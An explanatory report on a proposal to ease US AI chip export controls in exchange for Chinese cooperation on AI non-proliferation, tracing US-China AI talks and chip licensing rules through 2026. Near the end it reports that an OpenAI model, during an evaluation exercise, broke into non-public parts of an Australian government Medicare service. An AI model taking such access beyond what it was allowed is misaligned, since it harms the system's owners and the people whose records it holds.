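# Trading AI chip controls for US-China cooperation on AI non-proliferation, and the Cold War precedents

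## What is the proposed trade?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make those chips. In April 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in the *New York Times* that these controls had failed and that Washington should offer to end them. In return, China would work with the United States on AI non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading to more states or to criminals and terrorists.

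Mallaby infers from a Cold War precedent that two governments can distrust each other deeply and still make a deal about a danger they share. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Six years later both signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

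Mallaby once supported the controls, in a long *Washington Post* essay of January 2023. His doubts began in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model despite them, and grew during an eight-day book tour of four Chinese cities in March 2026. He told The Wire China, a magazine that covers China's economy, that people there kept raising AI safety unprompted, although former Biden officials had led him to expect indifference. Mallaby concedes that his roughly thirty conversations, mostly with academics and people at technology companies, are thin evidence of what the Communist Party would sign. His book's translator warned him that elites discuss safety, but that the party has little will to do anything except accelerate.

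The question became urgent that spring because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the model's hacking abilities had exposed major software flaws, which banks hurried to fix. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model against the financial system. Mallaby put Chinese developers six to eight months behind the Americans, and they were giving away their best models.

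### Chips, compute and licences

AI chips, such as the H200 from the American market leader Nvidia, can do a very large number of simple calculations at once, as AI models require. Developers connect thousands of these chips in data centres and call the resulting computing power "compute". Training a model takes a lot of compute because the developer uses huge amounts of data to repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model for customers also takes chips, and the number needed grows with the number of customers.

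Compute matters so much because models improve fairly predictably as developers put more computing power and data into them, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws. Chris McGuire handled technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now Mallaby's colleague and regular opponent. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode that Mallaby hosted soon after the China trip, McGuire described how scaling laws shaped the policy. Not every official was sure that the pattern would continue, and McGuire considered it only a strong possibility. Officials decided that the controls would be worthwhile either way, and issued them a month before ChatGPT came out.

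Chips also make a convenient choke point because so few companies can produce them. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Five firms supply most of the advanced chipmaking equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. McGuire explained that Washington can claim authority over chips that foreign companies make because nobody can make an advanced chip without American technology at some step.

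The United States controls chip exports through licences. The Commerce Department decides which goods, software and technologies to control, a power outlined in the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company must apply to the department before sending a controlled item to a country for which the rules require a licence, and the department can agree, refuse or attach conditions. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chip-control relief could therefore be as small as a licence for the next chip up, or as large as the full repeal in Mallaby's April article.

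### Open-weight models

The non-proliferation half of the trade depends mainly on how companies release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on servers they control, and customers use them over the internet. Several leading Chinese developers instead release open-weight models, which means they publish the model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's best available model on a well-known leaderboard for one type of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

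A model of that size still needs a rack of expensive chips, but smaller ones increasingly do not. Stanford REAP's *China's AI Heist* describes open-weight models moving from data centres to laptops and phones, where they run without sending anything to a remote server.

Mallaby sees two dangers in this. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards that stop it from giving dangerous help, and nobody can switch it off afterwards. He contrasts these dangers with a large cyberattack in Mexico, in which the attackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The two companies cut off the attackers' access once they found out, which they couldn't have done if the attackers had been using a downloaded model.

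McGuire also worries about open-weight models, though he notes that American free speech law makes them hard to regulate. He and Mallaby agree that the best ones come from China. A ban that bound only American companies would leave those models available, so Mallaby thinks Washington needs Beijing's cooperation.

### What each side would give

The proposed US concession has varied. The April article proposed trading the chip controls as a whole. In an interview with The Wire China, published in May, Mallaby spoke of "the sweetener of removing or loosening the chip controls", but said he would not give them up unilaterally and accepted that talks could begin with the controls still in force. By late June he was willing to trade "a little bit of chip export throttling" for a joint agreement, in a conversation that the Council on Foreign Relations later released as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight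 Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*. The variation may only reflect the difference between an opinion article and a long conversation, but it matters because someone who rejects full repeal could still accept the June version.

Mallaby would ask China to join the United States in reviewing powerful models before release and controlling how companies release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Neither government would allow open weights for the dangerous ones. The two would then hold everyone else to the same standard, which Mallaby thinks they could do because no third country has chips, data centres and models of its own.

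The proposal closely follows the NPT in offering other countries something in return for compliance. That treaty let states without nuclear weapons have civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections and did not build a bomb. Similarly, the United States and China would help supply AI to any country that wanted it, as long as that country did not openly release dangerous models. A country with a responsible AI safety institute could hold its own "kill switch" for cutting off a misused model, instead of depending on one in America.

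Eliot Chen, interviewing Mallaby for The Wire China, asked what was left to negotiate if Chinese labs were going to restrict their strongest models anyway for domestic reasons. Mallaby agreed that they probably would, and took it as a sign that the two countries' interests overlap. But he could imagine Beijing keeping a Mythos-like model off the Chinese internet while letting an open-weight version go abroad, where it would mostly trouble the West. The little evidence since then points the other way. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings in July 2026 about limiting *foreign* access to advanced Chinese models, including open-source ones. Those were only discussions, though, and a limit meant to protect Chinese technology could be quite different from one meant to stop terrorists.

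Mallaby's case for the trade is that the chip controls sacrifice important cooperation with China. He told McGuire that the Biden administration faced two threats in 2022: that China would have powerful AI, and that terrorists and rogue states would. He thinks it had to choose between them, since China will not help to police everyone else while Washington treats it as the enemy and deprives it of chips. He considers the benefit of the controls small because Chinese labs remain only months behind and because he expects the advantage to go to whichever country puts AI to work fastest across its economy. He distinguishes his case from Nvidia's argument that selling to China keeps Chinese firms dependent on American chips, which he does not accept.

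Others want the controls tightened before or during any talks. Domino Theory counted McGuire and Anthropic among them in May 2026.

### Non-proliferation, arms control and crisis communication

AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* mentions arms control agreements, the non-proliferation regime and the nuclear hotlines together, but these agreements between Cold War rivals solve different problems.

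Non-proliferation means that those who already have a capability keep others from getting it. The NPT applies this to nuclear weapons. The protocol that Bessent announced during the Beijing summit of May 2026 was meant to apply it to AI, by keeping what Lawder called "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models.

Arms control means limits that rivals accept on their own weapons or capabilities. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The nearest equivalent for AI so far is an understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026 that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent described it to CNBC, according to AsiaOne. It covers how the two armed forces may use their own systems and does not address terrorists.

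Crisis communication is the least demanding form of cooperation, because the parties give up nothing and agree only to warn each other when something goes wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to establish a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

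Mallaby proposes easing chip controls in exchange for China's help against criminals, terrorists and rogue states, and he explicitly describes this as non-proliferation. He would rely on deterrence to prevent war between the US and China, as in the Cold War. In the June conversation, he even suggested that somewhat stronger Chinese AI might be stabilizing, since the only atomic attacks in history took place while one country had a monopoly on the bomb. He can also imagine "some bilateral limits on the arms race", but separately from this trade.

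Critics often respond to Mallaby's proposal as if it were arms control. In the Council on Foreign Relations episode, he asked whether the Biden administration could have recruited China in 2022 to help control the spread of AI around the world. McGuire replied that Beijing sees arms control as "something that the United States did to the Soviet Union" to make it lose the Cold War, and would never have been receptive to "this arms control pitch". That may be a fair account of Chinese attitudes, but it applies most directly to an agreement under which China would limit its own strength. A government could reject such limits and still want to keep a model that can design bioweapons away from terrorists, and McGuire himself says no government wants a model like that in circulation. He also recalls that Washington and Moscow quietly cooperated on permissive action links, coded locks that stop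 a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a warhead, while they opposed each other on almost everything else.

Mallaby's plan would let China build AI models as powerful as it liked, for its army as well as its companies, provided that nobody could download the dangerous ones. China would have to put its own labs under government review and stop openly releasing their most powerful models. Mallaby calls the move away from open weights "a big regime shift", and Beijing could easily see these requirements as a limit on China.

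Other objections address the proposal directly. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told Mallaby that it is far easier to define a nuclear weapon in a treaty than to define which uses of AI are unacceptable. McGuire points out that if the best open-weight models are Chinese, restricting China's compute is itself a way to slow the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks parts of the NPT idea could work for AI, even amid fierce competition. But if stopping terrorists is in China's interest anyway, he sees no reason for the United States to hand over its most advanced technology to get China's agreement.

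## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI so far?

The official talks partly test McGuire's objection that China needs no concessions to act in its own interest. With the chip controls in force, the two governments have discussed AI several times since May 2024 and agreed on a few things. None of these agreements is a treaty, which the US Senate would have to approve by a two-thirds vote. They are recorded in official announcements, a spokesman's answer to a reporter and, for two of the most interesting, television interviews with Bessent.

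### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting was the two governments' first formal exchange on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares the two sides' accounts of it.

The two governments sent different kinds of officials. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the US side, which included senior officials working on AI safety and critical technologies. China's foreign ministry put its department for North America and Oceania in charge, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical AI rules. The science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the state planning agency played supporting roles. Geopolitechs infers that Washington wanted a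 specialized channel on safety and misuse, while Beijing saw AI as another subject that could help steady the relationship, as climate talks had.

At the talks, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which probably meant surveillance and disinformation. The Chinese objected strongly to American pressure on their AI industry, including the export controls on chips. Beijing therefore linked the controls to AI talks two years before Mallaby did, but as a complaint. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it offered anything in return for easing them.

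Afterwards the governments issued separate readouts, or short official summaries. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both accepted that AI brings great opportunities and serious risks, and that the world needs some way of governing it. They disagreed about who should govern it. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role, and rules based on broad consensus rather than the wishes of a few countries. The United States did not endorse this, and was wary even of words like "rules" and "standards". China's position is awkward for Mallaby's plan to have two countries set the standard.

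Geneva committed neither government to anything. They later agreed to hold a second round, but Biden left office without one.

Biden and Xi reached one definite understanding at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI must not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

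The Lima statement is a political promise. A government that broke it would be embarrassed but would not violate a treaty, and the leaders set up no way to check each other's compliance. Both probably gave up little by making it, since it is hard to see why either would want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise also covers only that decision, so AI that interprets radar warnings or recommends targets could still strongly influence a president who formally makes it.

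### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Washington was lukewarm about reviving the safety talks. The two governments argued mostly about chip controls and compute, Geopolitechs reports. Interest recovered in the spring of 2026, after Mythos gave officials a concrete example of what they might need to discuss.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), leaves out AI. It lists two new boards for trade and investment, a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year and Chinese assurances on rare earths.

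Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI guardrails, but that these were hard to adopt while the two countries were competing. He added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

Bessent's protocol is the closest either government has come to Mallaby's non-proliferation aim. But it was an American official's description of the talks' purpose, and he gave no details of what each side would have to do. Guo described the purpose much more broadly, as promoting the development and governance of AI for the benefit of humanity, and did not mention terrorists or criminals.

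Former officials gave Washington another reason to hold AI safety talks, even if no agreement followed. They argued that the talks would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported that July in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi began a state visit to Washington. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence saying that the two teams held dialogues on AI. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the officials had discussed a channel for communicating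 concerns about AI. Creating that channel was Bessent's focus that weekend, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva, but now the officials who negotiate tariffs were in charge. That could make a bargain like Mallaby's easier to arrange, because the same people would be handling both AI and trade concessions. However, the Commerce Department controls chip licences, and Bessent runs the Treasury. AsiaOne reported in November that he had spoken publicly of differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, although by then he was playing them down.

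Xi's visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later the White House published a list of outcomes that included AI, and China published its own list the next day. The paper was still right about the legal form, since the two governments issued separate texts and no joint document.

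The two texts match closely. The governments established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this as the seventh of eight items, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

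*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official versions together, and they differ in two places. The White House calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House also says the two leaders agreed on the new name, but China's text does not use it. The difference is probably just one of labels, but a government deciding whether to report an incident will need to know which systems the term covers.

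The other difference is that the Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese promised it "in November 2026". Both called it the *next* exchange, which suggests they counted the New York talks as the first.

These texts require each government to talk and to help set up a line of communication, but not to restrict any model, share test results or act against anyone else who misuses AI. The agreed wording does not mention non-state actors, who were the subject of Bessent's protocol in May.

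Trump was also less enthusiastic than Beijing. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

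During the visit, the two militaries separately promised to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as ...", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but it would help if one side mistook an AI incident for an attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out US goals for the next round. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology. He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the dialogue does not include these topics.

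Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They were visibly friendly. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not report any agreement on AI. It has one sentence from each leader that touches on the subject, and it presents these as separate remarks. Xi called for stronger communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and ensure it always stays under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua does report an agreement to draw up an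 action plan for "strategic stability", Xi's phrase for the relationship as a whole.

The understanding on military AI comes from Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, in which he counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. As quoted by AsiaOne, he first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without a human being involved. The first wording would require a human to take part whenever a drone picked a target, while the later ones would let an army automate everything smaller than a major operation. None of the wordings specifies whether the human has to make the decision or only approve what the machine proposes.

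China may have accepted this privately and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general remark about human control. Either way, the only evidence for the understanding is one American official's account, which makes it weaker than the Lima statement even though it covers much more. Bessent insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it. In the same interview, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

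In front of the other leaders, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An American president could reject global regulation and still accept a deal with China alone, but Mallaby's deal would soon extend to other countries.

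### The November session and the incident channel

It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The two governments had not announced a date by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's report from Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's account of Bessent's interview mentions a session. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the session as scheduled for that month.

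The governments may count the leaders' meeting as the November exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. If officials did hold a separate session, Bessent and He are the most likely to have led it, because they led the talks in New York.

The incident channel was also unfinished. Bessent said it was meant to let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes found that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz had noticed much the same gaps when the White House announced the channel in September.

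A recent case shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had viewed individual patients' records. An American model had broken into a foreign government's system, but the government was not China's and the harm seems to have been small. Washington and Beijing have published nothing that an American official could use to decide whether to inform Beijing of an incident like this.

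Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have tariffs to negotiate, because their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### What kind of commitments are these?

The dialogue is only a forum, which the governments could use for non-proliferation, arms control or crisis communication. The more specific commitments are grouped below.

| Kind | Commitment | Public record |
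|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Beijing, May 2026) | Bessent's television interview |
| Arms control | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | White House announcement |
| Arms control | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Bessent's television interview |
| Crisis communication | A channel for AI incidents (Washington, September 2026) | Matching lists from both governments |

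Crisis communication is the only kind of AI cooperation on which the two governments have published matching texts in 2026. Abiri points out in Caixin that incident reporting works only after something has gone wrong. By then, it would be too late to recall an open-weight model.

The United States has stated an aim on AI non-proliferation, but there is no record of China accepting any obligation. The two governments do make joint statements about the spread of nuclear weapons. In May, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed that they wanted North Korea to give up its own. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated the position on Iran in September. Those statements concern restraint by third countries, whereas Mallaby's version of non-proliferation for AI would begin with restraint by Chinese companies.

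There is no public sign that the United States eased chip controls in exchange for any of these commitments. The White House might well leave an American concession out of a fact sheet, but China would have had good reason to publicize one. Its September list includes an arrangement for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts and does not mention chips. The new Board of Trade could not easily have handled such a concession, because it covers only non-sensitive goods. The H200 licences do not look like part of an exchange either, since Trump announced in December 2025, five months before the Beijing summit, that he would allow those sales.

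Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips, AsiaOne reported. Analysts thought the new curbs would test the fragile détente between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), but Xi still asked at the meeting for closer coordination on AI safety.

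China has therefore agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel without getting chips in return, as McGuire would expect. But neither would require Beijing to stop a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model, which is the concession Mallaby wants in exchange for chips.

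## What do the chip controls hold back, and what would relief be worth to China?

Whether the US could trade chips for that concession depends on how badly China needs the chips and whether Beijing would let its companies have them. Chinese companies are short of computing power and pay high prices for Nvidia's processors, but for much of 2026 their government has kept out chips that Washington had already approved.

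### The performance threshold

The Commerce Department decides which chips need a licence mainly by a score called total processing performance (TPP). The score is the chip's speed in teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it calculates with. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers half as fast as 8-bit ones gets the same score for both.

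A chip needs a licence for China if it scores 4,800 or more, according to the Japanese company Timewell. A chip that scores at least 1,600 also needs one if its "performance density" (the score divided by its area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or more. Without the density rule, a buyer could get round the limit by linking many small, efficient chips.

Nvidia designed the H20, its chip for China, to stay under these limits. It runs at 296 teraflops with 8-bit numbers, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368, about half the main threshold. Its density is only about 2.9, because Nvidia cut the chip's performance but kept it full-sized, at roughly 814 square millimetres.

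TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200's speed as 3,958 teraflops, which assumes that the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The ordinary speed is half that, 1,979 teraflops, and multiplying it by 8 gives a score of 15,832. This is 3.3 times the main threshold and 6.7 times the H20's score. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as almost ten times over the threshold, which is correct if the lower threshold of 1,600 is used.

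*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives scores for the main Chinese chips, which are compared with Nvidia's below.

| Chip | Score | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.5 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 4,493 | 0.9 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5,120 | 1.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 3.3 |

The score understates the H20's performance. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, and Nvidia left the H20's memory fast. Timewell reports that on some of this work the H20 beats the H100, a far more powerful chip, by over 20 percent. The scores overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performed only 60 percent as well in practice as the H100, which scores about the same as the H200.

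### Limits on making chips

The rules restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to manufacture them, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained when it revised the rules. A ban on sales alone would achieve little if China could make equivalent chips itself. Chinese companies may not have TSMC make advanced AI chips for them in Taiwan, and Chinese factories may not buy the best chipmaking equipment.

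In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire argued that the limits on chipmaking equipment had done the most damage. They have left SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for its A100 chip in 2020. Huawei's published plans showed its 2026 chips scoring lower than its 910C, which McGuire took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make good chips in large numbers.

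Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits right beside the processor. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added controls on this memory and on more chipmaking equipment (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024). The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2025, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Some chips use two dies, which explains only part of the difference.

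### From the first ban to the H200

The October 2022 rules barred sales to China of any AI chip as capable as the A100. The Commerce Department tightened them a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by sending Nvidia a letter, without publishing a rule. It raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent the same day. In July it reversed itself and promised Nvidia licences. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes how officials then presented the ban as having been a bargaining chip all along. Lutnick suggested that the United States had given way in return for rare earth magnets, which China had been withholding. Bessent had earlier told the Senate that "there would be no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

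If Lutnick was right, the United States has already traded chip-control relief to China, though in exchange for minerals. The administration also had a commercial reason, because Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. His reasoning is close to the Nvidia argument that Mallaby rejects.

Rhodium Group calls the Biden policy "freeze-in-place" because it held China to a fixed level of chip performance while American chips improved. Rhodium calls the newer approach a "sliding scale", in which the United States lets China buy better chips as Huawei's improve. The sliding scale makes the chip controls less useful for bargaining. If Washington loosens them whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing can get relief by subsidizing Huawei and has less reason to restrict its AI companies in exchange.

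Trump turned down sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip made for China, but announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200. Until 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse applications to export such chips to China. Under a rule issued that day, it considers them case by case if the chip's performance score is under 21,000 and it moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory. The H200 meets both limits, but Blackwell chips of the B200 class score too high.

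Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), the seller must certify that the order will not delay chips for American customers or take factory capacity from more advanced chips. It may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must name remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from the shipment.

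The new policy covers only exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Chips for China therefore have to pass through America, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them. *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

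The department kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that wanted to install such chips outside China. That would matter for Mallaby's plan, in which China helps supply AI to countries that follow the rules. McGuire could find no large AI chip clusters abroad that a Chinese company owned and operated, and he thinks looser controls would let China build them.

### The November 2026 rule

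Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The controls applied to shipping chips, so a customer in Beijing could use one in Malaysia over the internet. Stan (2026) reported in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that the Institute for Progress had forecast that remote access would account for nearly a third of China's advanced compute.

The rule that the Commerce Department released just before the Shenzhen summit is meant to close this route. It took effect on 19 November. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as a combined score of 12 million. An H200 scores 15,832, so a data centre can still rent Chinese customers the equivalent of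 about 758 H200s. Data centres that work together as one system share a single allowance, so splitting a system across several buildings does not raise the limit.

Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would limit their future supply of chips, which a data centre company can hardly do without.

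The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass the chips on to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). American companies operating in the five countries can qualify for an exemption but must report their shipments.

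Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, and they can use foreign data centres for systems that recommend videos or products. Stan attributes both exceptions to Bloomberg. Under the first, a Chinese developer could in principle move its rented computing to Virginia or Texas, where US authorities could more easily monitor or stop it.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by accusing Washington of "economic coercion" and promising necessary measures. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. If that bargain holds, China is already supplying minerals partly to avoid tighter controls, and any relief offered for AI cooperation would have to compete with the concessions China can get in exchange for minerals.

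### Have the licensed chips reached China?

Some of Nvidia's H200 chips have reached China, but far fewer than Washington was willing to allow. By May 2026 the United States had approved H200 sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In mid-July a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped. The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times.

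Beijing caused most of the delay. China's state planning agency has to approve each purchase, and regulators told companies to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for the purposes of the American controls, those chips had already reached China.

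Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation products to China in the three months to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported, and its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say for how long. If those sales had covered the whole Hong Kong stockpile, each chip would have sold for an implausibly low $4,000, so Nvidia probably still owns most of the stockpile.

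Beijing says it wants to depend less on American technology. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running finished models. That would guarantee a market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals while letting Chinese labs use Nvidia chips for training, where domestic chips are weakest.

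McGuire thought Beijing's earlier decision to block the H20, in 2025, was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China was too short of compute to turn any away. Trump approved a better chip soon afterwards, which fits that explanation, but Beijing then restricted that chip too. It might still be holding out for Blackwell, but the simpler explanation is that it wants to avoid depending on American chips, as it says.

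The companies want more imported chips than their government allows. An eight-chip H200 server cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in October, three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia product that the controls permit, with a combined list price above $35 billion. But American negotiators would be dealing with the Chinese government, which seems to value imported chips much less than the companies do.

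### How much compute does China lack?

McGuire compared the total computing power of the chips Huawei and Nvidia would make each year, multiplying the number of chips by each chip's performance score. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate he used, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's output would equal about 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei made half as many chips, its share would fall from under 3 percent in 2025 to 1 percent in 2027.

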